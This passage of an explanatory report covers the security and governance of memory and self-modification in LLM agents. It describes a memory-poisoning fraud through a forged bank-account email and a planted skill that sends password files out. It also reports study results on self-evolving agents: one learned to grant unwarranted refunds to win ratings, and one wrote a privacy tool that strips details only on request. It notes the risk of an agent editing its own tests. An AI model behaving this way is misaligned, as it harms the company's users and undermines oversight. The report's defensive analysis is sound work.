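Lin, Hao and colleagues, most of whom work for the agent-memory company MemTensor, turn controls like these into formal requirements in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026). They want every memory to have an authenticated source with permission to write it. An auditor should be able to trace each memory through any summaries to the event that created it, and a search should return only memories that the person or agent asking may see. The other two requirements, rollback and verified forgetting, apply after something has gone wrong.

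Provenance matters even when nobody is attacking the agent. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which agents' notes sometimes stated a user's claim more confidently than the user had. Ding and colleagues report another in which a memory that kept an outdated conclusion but lost its source was worse than an empty memory, because the agent had nothing to correct the mistake with.

Deployers can also keep separate stores for each user, project or agent. Lin and colleagues also describe tests with invented users in which a shared store returned one user's memories to another. Separate stores prevented this, as did filtering by owner or checking ownership before the results reached the model. Separate stores are the easiest of these to understand and audit, but they stop an agent from using in one project what it learned in another.

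Stability Solutions gives Howard, its public-facing agent, a separate memory that holds only the data its internal agents select. A visitor who gains control of Howard can't extract a trade secret that was never in that memory. Visitors also aren't a source for it, which makes it harder for them to plant a false memory. The separate memory will matter more once employees stop vetting visitors' messages. According to IMDA, the company expects this vetting to become unnecessary eventually.

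### A forged note about a bank account

On 3 March, a fraudster posing as supplier 118 emails the shared inbox, writing that the supplier has changed banks and asking the accounts department to use a new account number from now on. No bill is attached, so the agent makes no payment and nothing looks wrong. The agent saves the new number in its supplier notes. On 24 March, a genuine bill for €1,450 arrives, the software retrieves the notes on supplier 118, and the agent enters a payment to the fraudster's account.

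This is memory poisoning, in which someone gets false or malicious content into an agent's persistent memory so that it affects later work. A filter that checks only the current run will find nothing suspicious on 24 March, because both the bill and the request to pay it are genuine.

When the agent writes a note, the software could refuse it if it contains an account number. Little would be lost, because the agent's notes exist to record billing habits. The software could instead hold the note until a clerk has called the supplier on the phone number already on file. Asking a second model to look for suspicious content is less reliable here, because the note is false but contains no command. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which plain false statements got past this kind of screening.

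Before giving the agent a note, the software can check the note's recorded source. If the source is an email from an unverified sender, the software can withhold the note whenever the agent is preparing a payment. This works only if information copied from the note keeps its original source. If the agent includes the change of bank in a weekly summary and the software records the agent as the source, the false number appears to come from inside the company. To prevent this, the software should give a summary no more authority than the least trusted note that went into it.

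The fraud fails at payment if the tool accepts only a supplier number and an amount, and the payment system looks up the account. If the tool accepts account numbers, it can check them against the supplier file, as AGENTCAP's rules would, provided it doesn't treat the agent's notes as a trusted source. Either way, the false note stays in memory but can't redirect the money.

The payment control is the strongest of these because it works whatever the agent believes. But it doesn't help when a false note affects the agent's judgement and the payment stays within the control's limits. A dishonest supplier might write that the company has agreed to an 8% price rise. The agent could then accept a €1,566 charge for an order worth €1,450, and the control would allow it because the money goes to the right account and the amount is below the €2,000 ceiling. Only a check when the note is written or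 retrieved, or a person who knows the contract, would catch the error.

A planted memory also can do harm only if the agent later retrieves it. Lin and colleagues describe an attack that needed a single interaction with the agent. The planted memory worked in 76.6% of the cases in which the agent retrieved it, but in only 35.6% overall.

### Rules on what to keep and what to surface

In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) separately test a retention rule, which determines what a memory system stores, and a recall rule, which determines which stored memories reach the agent. The researchers, from the Mila institute in Quebec and from Mozilla, applied these rules to MilaMem, a memory system they built for the purpose. Mozilla funded the work.

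In the privacy test, the agent had to write a message to someone, using a memory that contained both suitable and unsuitable personal details. Under the recall rule, a second model was to release sensitive information only when the task clearly needed it. In the retention test, each user prohibited one category of information, such as health. The poisoning test added 360 misleading or malicious memories to the system and checked whether the agent's answers followed them.

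| Rule | What Goel and colleagues measured | Without the rule | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Messages that disclosed an unsuitable detail | 57.6% | 31.8% |
| Recall | Helpful messages | 74.9% | 70.1% |
| Recall | Messages that were helpful and disclosed nothing unsuitable | 30.9% | 46.0% |
| Retention | Prohibited facts the system could later recall | up to 100% | up to 15.6% |
| Retention | Permitted facts the system could later recall | 100% | 84.5% |
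| Retention | Poisoned memories that did not influence the answer | 40.0% | 85.0% |
| Recall | Poisoned memories that did not influence the answer | 40.0% | 82.2% |
| Both | Poisoned memories that did not influence the answer | 40.0% | 88.6% |

The rules clearly helped, but the retention rule also dropped 164 of 1,056 permitted facts, and the agent can't recover a dropped fact that later turns out to be useful. A recall rule is easier to adjust because the information stays in storage, but that information could be exposed if someone breaks into the store or loosens the rule. Retention rules therefore suit information that the agent should never have, such as account numbers in the supplier notes, while recall rules suit information whose proper use depends on the task.

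With both rules in place, 41 of the 360 poisoned memories still influenced the agent. A language model interpreted all the rules, so each decision was an estimate. A fixed rule that blocks account numbers would be more predictable, but it wouldn't stop a false price agreement. Goel and colleagues tested the rules on only one memory system, in chats with a single user. Models scored most of the answers, and the researchers didn't check those models against human judgement. So the large differences in the table are more informative than the exact percentages.

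A deployer can learn little from a memory system's accuracy scores about what the system will reveal. HippoRAG 2, which came first on one of the main recall tests, produced helpful messages in 94.8% of the privacy tasks but disclosed something unsuitable in 71.7%.

### Records that are withdrawn but still in use

Many memory systems keep outdated records so that someone can later see what the agent knew at a given time. They mark the old record as withdrawn and add the new one. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether five such systems act on the mark. In each of nine scenarios, the memory held a withdrawn record that allowed a harmful action and a current policy that forbade it. An agent queried the memory with an ordinary question and then chose what to do. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release.

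| Memory system | What it does by default with a withdrawn record | Withdrawals it recorded when it had to learn of them from ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returns it, with its status available to the application | 4 of 9 |
| Zep | Returns it without revealing its status | 6 of 9 |
| mem0 | Filters it out, unless a developer switches the filter off | 0 of 9 |
| langmem | Overwrites it | 0 of 9 |
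| cognee | Deletes it | 0 of 9 |

The main results come from Graphiti and from mem0 with its filter switched off. Both returned the withdrawn record every time and ranked it above its replacement. Old policies tended to have more absolute wording, and Shen and colleagues think the search favoured it. The agents took the harmful action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). The rate ranged from 15.0% to 60.0% across nine models, with no sign that more capable models did better. The application gave the model only the text of the two records, so the model had no reliable way to tell which was current.

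Three of the defences that the researchers tested gave very different results:

| Defence | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| An instruction to disregard outdated facts | 37.2% |
| A check on the chosen action | 18.1% |
| A filter that removes withdrawn records at retrieval | 0% |

The check on the chosen action had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers gave it the text of the withdrawn records. The filter needed only the mark already in the store. Turning on the filter, a single setting in mem0, cut the rate of harmful actions from 42.1% to zero. A deployer should find out whether its memory system has such a filter and whether it is on.

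A filter can't remove memories that haven't been marked, and the last column of the systems table shows how often memories go unmarked. When the researchers supplied the policy change as ordinary text, mem0, langmem and cognee kept both versions and marked neither. Agents didn't always follow the old policy in these cases. They took the harmful action in 5.4% of trials with cognee, 10.0% with Graphiti and 44.9% with Zep.

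For such cases, Shen and colleagues built a guard that compares the retrieved records and withholds the older of two that conflict. It reduced Zep's rate only to 38.9%. An early version used the search ranking to guess which record was newer. With one store, it withheld the current policy and kept the old one, which raised harmful actions from zero to 100%. When the finished guard can't determine which record is newer, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

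The filter also fails if a withdrawn rule has already influenced a decision that the agent then saves. In a test on Graphiti, an agent acted on the old policy with no filter in place, and the researchers stored its decision as a new record. When they turned the filter on for later agents, these agents still took the harmful action in 71.6% of runs, and the rate reached 83.1% by the third agent. The filter missed the saved decision because it was stored as a current record and so had no mark. When Graphiti's usual process decided what to save, it kept few of these decisions, and the first of the later agents took the harmful action in 7.5% of runs.

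Asking another agent to review the decision gave little protection when both agents used the same memory. The reviewer was asked a separate question and never saw the first agent's proposal, but it chose the harmful action in 96.3% of the cases where the first agent had. When the filter was on for every agent from the start, no agent chose the harmful action.

The researchers also gave agents decoy tools and a software rule that refused dangerous commands. Agents used a dangerous tool in 17.2% of runs with or without the rule, because the rule didn't cover most of the actions that the old policies allowed. Controls on tools can still stop harm from a bad memory, but only if they cover the harmful action, as the supplier lookup does for payments.

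Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, had a similar problem in practice. Its agent fills in security questionnaires using a client's policies and past answers. According to IMDA, the agent made mistakes when it used expired documents, or earlier questionnaires that had relied on them. The developers recorded each document's version, expiry date and relationship to other documents, and used software to select only current ones. They fixed the selection instead of asking the model to be more careful, an approach that also worked for Shen and colleagues.

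### Why deletion is difficult

When the accounts department discovers the forged bank details, it can delete the note. But the false account number may also be in the weekly summary, the search index, the run log and a backup. If the agent has concluded that "supplier 118 often changes its details", a search for the number won't find that conclusion, so it will remain. Deleting records also won't recover the payment the company has already sent.

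Goel and colleagues tested whether users could delete a memory by asking the agent to forget it. Of the five memory systems tested, MilaMem complied with 47% of requests, Letta with 19%, and the other three with none. No system succeeded on more than 3.7% of requests to change a fact. A change counted as successful only if the agent stopped giving the old answer to questions that depended on that fact, a demanding but reasonable test. The zeros are partly due to how the researchers connected the systems. Mem0, for example, can delete a record by its number, but the agent in the test had no access to that function. An administrator may therefore be able to delete memories that a user can't.

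Even MilaMem's successes were not full deletions. It hides the chosen memories from search but keeps them in a raw log.

Software can also delete derived memories if it has recorded which sources went into each one. LinEra, a system that Lin and colleagues describe, uses encryption to make every memory derived from a deleted source unreadable. The amount lost depends on how much conversation each summary covers. When the system summarised whole conversations, forgetting 1% of the exchanges erased 73.0% of the derived memories, and the agent's score on questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8. When it summarised four exchanges at a time, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the derived memories, and the score fell only from 31.8 to 30.7. An organisation that expects deletion requests can limit this loss by having its agents summarise a few exchanges at a time.

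### Verified forgetting

Lin and colleagues define verified forgetting as a limit on how often deleted information can still come out:

Pr(a test question exposes X after deletion) ≤ ε

X is the deleted information, and ε is the highest exposure rate the organisation will accept. Before testing, the organisation has to set ε, list the stores and access routes the claim covers, and say how it will choose the questions. It also has to show that X was present or accessible before the deletion, because a system that never had X could also pass the test.

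If the accounts department sets ε at 1% and three of 200 questions reveal the false account number, the rate is 1.5% and the deletion fails. If none of the 200 reveal it, the true rate could still be almost 1.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Assuming the questions are independent, the department would need about 300 with no exposures to support a claim that the rate is no more than 1%. Even then, the claim would cover only the places the department had listed, so the number could still be in the backup if that had been left out.

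### Rollback

Instead of deleting memories one by one, an organisation can return the whole memory to an earlier state. Lin and colleagues require the result to satisfy

L(rollback(Mₜ, t₀)) = Pₜ(L(Mₜ₀))

Mₜ is the memory now and Mₜ₀ is the memory at the earlier time. L selects the part the agent can use, and Pₜ applies today's deletions and access rules. The restored memory must therefore match the old one except for anything the organisation has since deleted or restricted.

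Suppose the company has a copy of the agent's memory from 1 March and discovers the forgery on 30 March. On 10 March, it deleted a note about a former employee of another supplier at her request. Restoring the copy would remove the forged bank details, but it would also bring back the note about her unless the software repeated the deletion. The company would also lose every accurate note added since 1 March. It could instead remove only the forged note and any notes derived from it, but that again requires a complete record of where each note came from.

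Rollback can also cause new harm. If the invoice agent relies on its memory to know which bills it has paid, restoring the copy from 1 March makes it forget that month's payments, and it may send them again. Ding and colleagues warn that rollback can repeat payments in this way and bring old permissions back into force. The payment system should therefore keep its own record of paid bills, outside the memory the company restores, and refuse duplicates.

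Researchers have paid little attention to any of this. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues examined, only 27 offered some form of rollback, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it used.

### What commercial products offer

Many organisations get agent memory as part of an assistant they buy, and can use only the controls its vendor provides. In ChatGPT Business, OpenAI ties memories to individual accounts, so colleagues don't share them. A workspace owner can switch memory off for everyone, but this also deletes members' saved memories, so it is a drastic way to remove one false memory. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise* lists memory among the features that administrators control through permissions and roles.

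Microsoft lets administrators search, export and delete what Microsoft 365 Copilot remembers about a user, so they can respond when someone asks for their data. But they can't set a time limit for memories. If a company's policy deletes Copilot chats after three months, the memories remain.

Microsoft's *RM569612* (2026), a product roadmap entry from August, describes a feature in development that would keep past versions of Copilot's memories for security and compliance investigations. The feature could help an investigator find out when a false memory appeared, but it would also create more copies for the company to find when it has to delete something.

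Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps its memory in files that people can read and edit. A file's location shows whether it applies to one project or one user. Ding and colleagues note that the files only guide the model unless the deployer adds limits on tools, so a rule in one of them is a prompt-level instruction.

Ding and colleagues compared the public documentation of several products and found that users and administrators can usually view, edit or switch off memory. They can rarely see which earlier memories a memory came from, what permissions applied when the system wrote it, or how to reverse an outside action it influenced. Deletion can also take several steps. A ChatGPT user, for example, has to deal separately with saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps. The vendors may have better controls internally, but a customer can't use them to trace the forged bank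 details through its own assistant.

### Storage limitation and erasure

When an agent's memory contains personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation requires more than the ability to turn the memory off. Under its storage limitation principle, an organisation may keep data that identifies people only for as long as it needs the data for the purpose for which it holds it. The right to erasure lets people demand deletion in certain circumstances, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. The organisation must normally respond within a month. The right has exceptions, including for data that the law requires the organisation to keep.

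Suppose a sales manager leaves supplier 118 and asks the company to erase what it holds about her. Her name is on old invoices, which tax and accounting rules usually require the company to keep for some years. No such rule covers the agent's note that she "gives a discount if asked before Friday", so the company has to delete it and any summary that still identifies her. A search for her name would miss a summary that calls her "the former sales manager at supplier 118", so the company needs links from each summary to its sources. Hiding the note from the agent, as MilaMem does, isn't enough, because the company still holds the data.

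Audit logs can conflict with this right. A log that nobody can alter is good evidence of what an agent did, but Ding and colleagues point out that it also makes deletion impossible. The company can avoid much of the conflict by keeping personal details out of the log. Lin and colleagues note that a record of which memories depended on which others doesn't need to contain the deleted text. The log could show that the agent used note 5310 on 24 March without repeating the note's contents. The note number may still count as personal data for as long as the company can link it to her, so the log needs a time limit too.

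Storage limitation is easier to automate, because software can give each memory an expiry date when it writes it. That date should not move just because the agent uses the memory again. Lin and colleagues warn that systems which keep the memories an agent has retrieved often or recently can preserve harmful ones and discard useful ones. Under such a rule, the forged account number would last longer each time supplier 118 sent a bill, because the agent would retrieve it again. The accounts department could instead set the note to expire twelve months after a person last confirmed it.

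## Who may change an agent, and may it change itself?

An agent's memory can hold facts, such as "Supplier 118 bills delivery separately", and rules, such as "pay any bill that exceeds the order only by a delivery charge". Saving that rule changes how the invoice agent handles every later bill. If an employee added the same sentence to the agent's instructions, the company would probably want someone to check it first, and it has the same reason to check a rule the agent saves itself.

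The 2026 survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* covers agents that keep updating their own memory entries, tool definitions, saved skills, workflow rules or even model weights (the numbers in a model that training adjusts). All of these can shape later decisions, so a change that helps with one task can cause harm in another.

### Four kinds of iteration

"Iteration" can mean that an agent corrects its own draft or that a developer retrains the model. These are very different changes, and a deployer needs to keep four processes apart:

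| Process | Example for the invoice agent | Who or what makes the change | How visible it is | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrying and self-criticism within a task | Searches again after finding no matching order | The agent | Appears in the run's log and ends with the run | Caps on attempts, time and spending |
| Learning skills or procedures across tasks | Saves a method for matching part-deliveries | The agent, or a program that reviews its past runs | Readable text or code, if someone looks | Tests before the agent can reuse it; version history |
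| Revision by staff | Rewords the instructions, adds a tool or swaps the model | Employees or contractors | As clear as the company's records | Change review, replay, staged release, rollback |
| Retraining the model | Trains the model on last year's invoices | The model's developer or a machine-learning team | Shows only in behaviour, because nobody can read weights as text | Full testing, as for a new model |

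A retry becomes a lasting change if the agent saves the lesson it drew from the failure. A limit on retries doesn't control what the agent saves, so the company needs a separate check when the agent saves a lesson.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) explains that where an agent stores what it learns affects how easily people can change it. People can revise or version individual records in an external store. Once training has spread an experience across a model's weights, it is hard to find, trace or delete, and correcting one fact can weaken unrelated abilities.

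### Caps on attempts and spending

Cyber Sierra's agent for security questionnaires puts each answer through two automatic reviews. In one, a language model judges whether the answer addresses the question, fits the retrieved evidence and avoids invented claims. The other scores the answer on measures such as faithfulness to that evidence. The agent revises an answer that fails, but the software ends the run if the answer hasn't passed both reviews within three rounds. According to IMDA, the agent cut a job of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes at a Hong Kong financial institution. IMDA doesn't report how often the agent reached the three-round limit or how many of the accepted answers were wrong.

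A cap on retries saves money and also limits the chance that a bad answer passes review. Suppose the agent can't answer a question correctly, and 10% of bad answers pass review. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a bad answer gets through is 10% after one round, 1 − 0.9³ = 27% after three and 65% after ten. With unlimited retries, one would almost certainly pass eventually. When the agent reaches the cap, the software should therefore give the question to a person instead of accepting the best draft so far.

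Software outside the model has to count the agent's attempts and spending. The accounts department might allow three attempts and €0.50 of model use per invoice, and send the invoice to a clerk when the agent reaches either limit. Repeating a search is harmless, but repeating a payment can pay the same invoice twice. If a payment call times out, the software should check whether the payment went through before trying again.

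### How a change by staff reaches the live agent

Dux and colleagues count the way a company introduces improvements among the arrangements that govern its agent. For the invoice agent, a careful process could run as follows:

1. Staff save the agent's current configuration as a numbered version. It includes the exact model, the instructions, the tools and their descriptions, the permissions, the software rules and any learned skills. The log records which version handled each invoice.
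2. Someone proposes a change, and a person who didn't write it decides how much review it needs.
3. Staff replay past invoices through the old and new versions in a sandbox, where the payment tool can't send money.
4. The new version handles a small share of live invoices, then a larger one.
5. If errors exceed a limit that staff set beforehand, the software goes back to the old version.

For step 2, IMDA suggests a light review for minor changes, such as refined prompts, and a full governance review for material ones, such as a new model or more autonomy. A change that affects high-stakes decisions may require an immediate new risk assessment. However, a reviewer who considers only which component changed can misjudge the risk. Deleting the word "not" from a prompt is a tiny edit, but it can reverse what the agent does, and IMDA warns that small modifications can have large effects in complex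 systems. It is safer to ask what the agent could do after the change that it couldn't or wouldn't do before. Firm limits in software make this easier to answer, because a new prompt can't raise the payment ceiling.

IMDA also recommends deciding in advance which events will trigger a review. Besides new models and tools, its list includes a change in the business, unusual or worsening behaviour, and new legal requirements, so a review may be due even if nobody has edited the agent.

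### What 300 clean replays prove

The agent now works for the whole corporate group and handles 10,000 invoices a month. It sends a clerk every invoice that doesn't match its order. Staff write a new matching rule that lets the agent pay an invoice if the only difference is a delivery charge from the supplier's price list. They replay 300 randomly chosen past invoices, compare the results with decisions clerks have confirmed, and find no errors.

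If the true error rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in 300 invoices is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is about 4.9% for an error rate of 1%, and exactly 5% for a rate of 0.99%, which is the 95% upper bound. A test with no errors therefore can't rule out an error rate of about 1%, which would mean about 100 wrong decisions among 10,000 invoices a month, though the true number may be zero.

The choice of invoices matters as much as the number. If only 30 of the 300 had an unexplained delivery charge, the new rule affected only those 30, and the upper bound on the error rate for invoices of that type is 9.5%. Staff could instead replay 300 past invoices that all have a delivery charge. If they found no errors, and 1,000 such invoices arrive each month, the upper bound would fall to about ten errors a month among them. That test would not cover other invoices, which is acceptable if the new rule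 is a line of code that applies only to delivery charges. If staff made the change by rewording the prompt, it could affect any invoice, so they would need to replay ordinary ones as well.

A staged release adds evidence while it limits the damage. Suppose the new version first handles 5% of one month's invoices and then 20% of the next month's, and a clerk checks them all and finds no errors:

| Evidence so far | Invoices checked | 95% upper bound | Possible errors per 10,000 invoices |
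|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 300 | 0.99% | 99 |
| Replay and 5% of one month | 800 | 0.37% | 37 |
| Replay, 5% of one month and 20% of the next | 2,800 | 0.11% | 11 |

At the replay's upper bound, the first live stage would produce about five wrong decisions instead of 100. The clerk has to check 2,500 live invoices, which is a lot of work. Checking only those on which the old and new rules disagree would save time but miss errors that both rules make. The figures also depend on next month's invoices resembling those in the tests, so they could be wrong if a new supplier bills in an unusual way.

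### Releasing an agent in stages

Staged release can also limit who uses an agent, which tools it has and which systems it can reach. Singapore's GovTech introduced two coding agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, in October 2025, and Claude Code in April 2026. At first only its own employees could use them, and only on systems that weren't critical and had limited access to data. The agents could use their built-in functions but couldn't connect to any MCP server.

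During this phase, GovTech set up central logging, tested a way for developers to reach approved MCP servers from a sandbox, and had testers attack the safeguards. The second phase, which was just starting when IMDA published its account, extends the agents to developers in other government agencies, and then to vendors and contractors. Developers get access to the approved servers on a separate schedule. GovTech's developers get them first, starting with the one for the design program Figma, and the rest of government gets them gradually.

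The first phase also showed GovTech which controls people found hard to use. GovTech replaced a complicated set-up, in which developers had to run their own containers, with the sandboxes built into the coding tools. It also let users choose a sandbox in which the agent could run some commands without asking each time. Both changes make it easier to work safely, but the second also gives the agent more autonomy, so it needs its own review. GovTech's account shows how to sequence a release, but it gives no figures for errors or incidents in either phase, so readers cannot tell how much harm the sequence prevented.

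Rollback is the last safeguard in such a release. It works quickly only if the old version is still complete and ready to run, since an old prompt may behave differently with a new model. It doesn't recover money the new version has wrongly paid out, and staff still have to look for notes and skills the agent saved while the faulty version was in use.

### Changes the deployer did not choose

The company rents its agent's model from a developer, who may replace or adjust it without asking. The owner of an MCP server can reword a tool's description or change what the tool returns. Any of these changes could alter the agent's behaviour without appearing in the company's own version history.

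Many model developers let customers choose a dated version that stays the same, which gives the company time to test a newer one. But developers eventually retire old versions. The company then has to replace the model by the developer's deadline and can't go back if the new one does worse. It should therefore treat the replacement as a separate major change and start the replays well before the retirement date.

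If the company can't fix the version, it can run a standard set of invoices every night and compare the results. Suppose an update makes the agent mishandle 2% of invoices. A nightly set of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a set of 300 has a 99.8% chance. When the test finds errors, the software can pause payments until someone has looked at them. The company can also ask for a contract term that requires advance notice of changes to the agent, which matters most when the vendor runs the whole agent and the company can't rerun the invoices itself.

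Limits outside the model stay in place when the model is updated, but they may not work equally well with every model. AGENTCAP's rules, for example, stopped every attack on GPT-5.4 but not every attack on GPT-4o. A company that changes models should retest its rules, even if the rules haven't changed.

### How learning from experience affects safety

An agent that learns from its own work can change far more often than staff would change it. Researchers have tested whether such learning makes agents less safe, even when nobody is trying to corrupt them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examined agents that updated their memory, tools, workflow or model. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let agents learn only from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful ones. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues,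 2026) compared a simulated personal assistant that could revise its instructions, memory procedures or skills with an otherwise identical agent that couldn't.

| Study | What the agent learned from or changed | What the researchers measured | Without the change | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Strategies from earlier programming tasks | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
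| Shao and colleagues | A workflow that software optimised for coding | Harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Harmless web tasks, with GPT-4o | Harmful web requests carried out | 37% | 50% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Harmless web tasks, with Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Harmful web requests carried out | 17% | 23% |
| Das and colleagues | Personal-assistant tasks with feedback | Later tasks completed | 35.7% | 47.2% |
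| Das and colleagues | Personal-assistant tasks with feedback | Unsafe behaviour in all the test tasks tried | 24.3% | 32.2% |

Zhao and colleagues found that the harmless experience made all seven models less safe on all three test collections. To check whether the longer context caused this, they replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o then carried out 38% of the harmful web requests, almost the same as before it had learned anything. The cause was therefore the content of the experience, which consisted of examples of how to get things done and contained little about when to refuse. Retrieving more examples at once made the agent even less safe.

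Saving examples of refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse some harmless requests. A company can't solve the problem by only adding warnings to an agent's memory, because too many warnings will stop the agent from doing its job.

Safety can also drop suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until between rounds 50 and 60, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It learned to associate refunds with good ratings and began to offer them too freely. A company that reviewed the agent once a quarter could have paid for many refunds before noticing the change.

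In SEABench's final safety tests, the learning agents failed 43.9% of the tests, while the unchanged agents failed none. GPT 5.6 Luna, the model with the fewest failures, failed 30.0%. These results overstate how often learning causes harm, because Das and colleagues deliberately searched for tasks that only the learning agent would fail. The figures in the table, 32.2% and 24.3%, give a fairer comparison because they include every version of a test task that the search tried, although the search also influenced which versions existed. They still show a clear increase in unsafe behaviour.

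Skills and tools were the riskiest things for the personal assistant to revise. Revising them led to failures in 55.8% of the final tests, compared with 38.8% for instructions and 37.1% for memory procedures. In one case, the agent wrote a tool that removed private details only if the caller asked for it, when removal should have been the default. A monitor that read the reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5, caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. The monitor did worst with skills and tools, because the agent's reasoning could look harmless even when the saved code was faulty.

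Letting the safety system learn can also make an agent safer. *SafeCoEvo* (2026) describes a separate safety layer that turns recent experience into written safety knowledge and, more slowly, trains a model to judge risks. Compared with the strongest alternative in the paper's tests, the layer reduced unsafe outcomes by 10.05% and raised task success by 12.15%. A deployer would have to test the layer's updates like any others.

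Warnings in the prompt helped only partly in Shao and colleagues' experiments. When they told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, it refused 66.9% of harmful requests, up from 54.4% but far below the original 99.4%.

### Checks before an agent reuses a skill

The Advanced Photon Source, a US research facility that produces intense X-rays, uses agents to help run instruments and analyse data. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting an agent adapt within approved limits during an experiment and propose new skills afterwards. It also recommends that a proposal take effect for everyone only after evaluation, expert review, versioning and approval, and that staff be able to reverse it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar process, in which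 the agent tests a skill in a sandbox, the skill moves to a staging library, and a person decides whether it goes into use.

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, automated much of this. When their agent did badly, it could write a new rule for itself, but software it couldn't edit decided whether to keep the rule. The software replayed up to three past failures and up to two past successes. It accepted a rule if a score for one of the failures rose by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 and no score in any replayed case fell by that much.

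The software rejected 383 rules based on replay. Of these, 211 had fixed the intended problem but broken something that worked before. A system that checked only whether the original problem was gone would have accepted all 211. The real number of harmful side effects was probably higher, because the software replayed at most two successful cases.

Agents with this system scored higher than unchanged agents in all 16 comparisons, although the difference was statistically clear in only two. Tayebati and colleagues didn't test an agent that kept every rule it wrote, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from the checks. The system cost 72% more to run than the unchanged agent and took 1.7 to 7 times as long. For tasks in a command-line environment, replay would have meant rebuilding the environment each time, so the software used a weaker test based on the next three sessions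 and rejected no rules.

Rules that pass a test individually can still do harm together. In one test, the average number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter of the run to 70 in the last, and the agent went from performing slightly better than its unchanged counterpart to slightly worse. The accounts department should therefore test each new rule the invoice agent learns and, from time to time, the whole set.

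*When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment at Tencent, the Chinese technology company. An agent that kept every skill it wrote completed 48% of its tasks after the first round of learning and 62% after the third, when it had 105 skills. By the fifth round it had 179 skills and completed only 50%. Another version could use a skill only after checks on its format, effects and content, and a test of how well the skills worked together. This version completed 72% of its tasks with 37 skills. Replaying tasks was the most important check, and without it the final result fell to 62%.

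Deleting bad skills afterwards helped little. When the researchers removed eight harmful skills of the 179, the success rate rose by about two percentage points. The agent had written later skills with the bad ones in its context, so the later skills repeated the same mistakes under other names. Even when they removed every skill that descended from the eight, the rate rose only to about 57%.

Shang and colleagues conclude that the damage is irreversible, but this applies only to removing skills from the current set. The company could avoid the problem by saving the whole library after each round and restoring the version from the third, though it would lose any good skills from later rounds. The experiment was also small. It used only 50 tasks, so each one changes the success rate by two percentage points, and the agent had learned from those same tasks. On 25 new tasks, the checked skills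 raised the same model's success rate from 32% to 44%.

### Unsafe skills that outlast the attack

Attackers can also exploit a skill library. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, describe a user who asks a coding agent to write a script that sends local settings files to a team address and to save the script as the standard method. Such files often contain passwords. Much later, when someone asks for the project's standard scripts, the agent follows the saved skill and sends the files again. As with the forged bank details, nothing in the later request looks suspicious.

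Mao and colleagues gave agents a mixture of malicious and ordinary tasks, erased everything except the skills the agents had saved, and then gave them harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method had saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. When they replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues, who tested whether harmless experience makes an agent more willing to carry out harmful requests, because Mao and colleagues tested for harm that nobody had requested.

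The researchers also compared several protections, using the OpenClaw agent with two learning methods:

| Protection | Harm in the new session | Useful work completed in the new session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve, which checks skills when the agent writes and reuses them | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP, which also tests whether a repaired skill is still useful | 5.3% | 52.0% |
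| SafeEvolve's controls, using only information about usefulness | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, an existing tool that applies fixed security rules | 4.7% | 60.0% |

SafeEvolve, the researchers' own system, had the lowest rate of harm, but it also made the agent much less useful. SecureClaw was almost as safe and made the agent more useful than it was without protection. Each row covers 150 tasks, so the difference between 4.0% and 4.7% is one task. A deployer could reasonably start with fixed rules and add checks by a language model for cases the rules miss.

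For the invoice agent, the simplest safeguard is to limit what a learned skill can do. A skill might tell the agent how to match part-deliveries, but it shouldn't give the agent access to new tools or data. The agent should also be unable to edit the tests, the acceptance limits or the record of approved skills. Otherwise it could put its own changes into use.

### Retraining the model

When a company retrains a model, it can't read the new weights to see what the model has learned, so it has to rely on tests. Shao and colleagues tested models that invented tasks and trained themselves on them. All of the models became less safe, although the training material contained nothing openly harmful. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

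Outside supervision during training may work better. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a separate language model gave feedback at different phases of self-training, which reduced the decline in safety and largely preserved the trained model's abilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* nevertheless advises against letting agents in live use change their own weights, because an agent could in principle alter its objectives that way. The invoice agent has little need to change its weights, because its suppliers' billing habits fit easily into notes and rules that a clerk can read.

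A company that retrains a model should keep the old weights and the exact training data. It can then return to the old model, even though it can't remove one bad lesson from the new one.

### How the law treats systems that change

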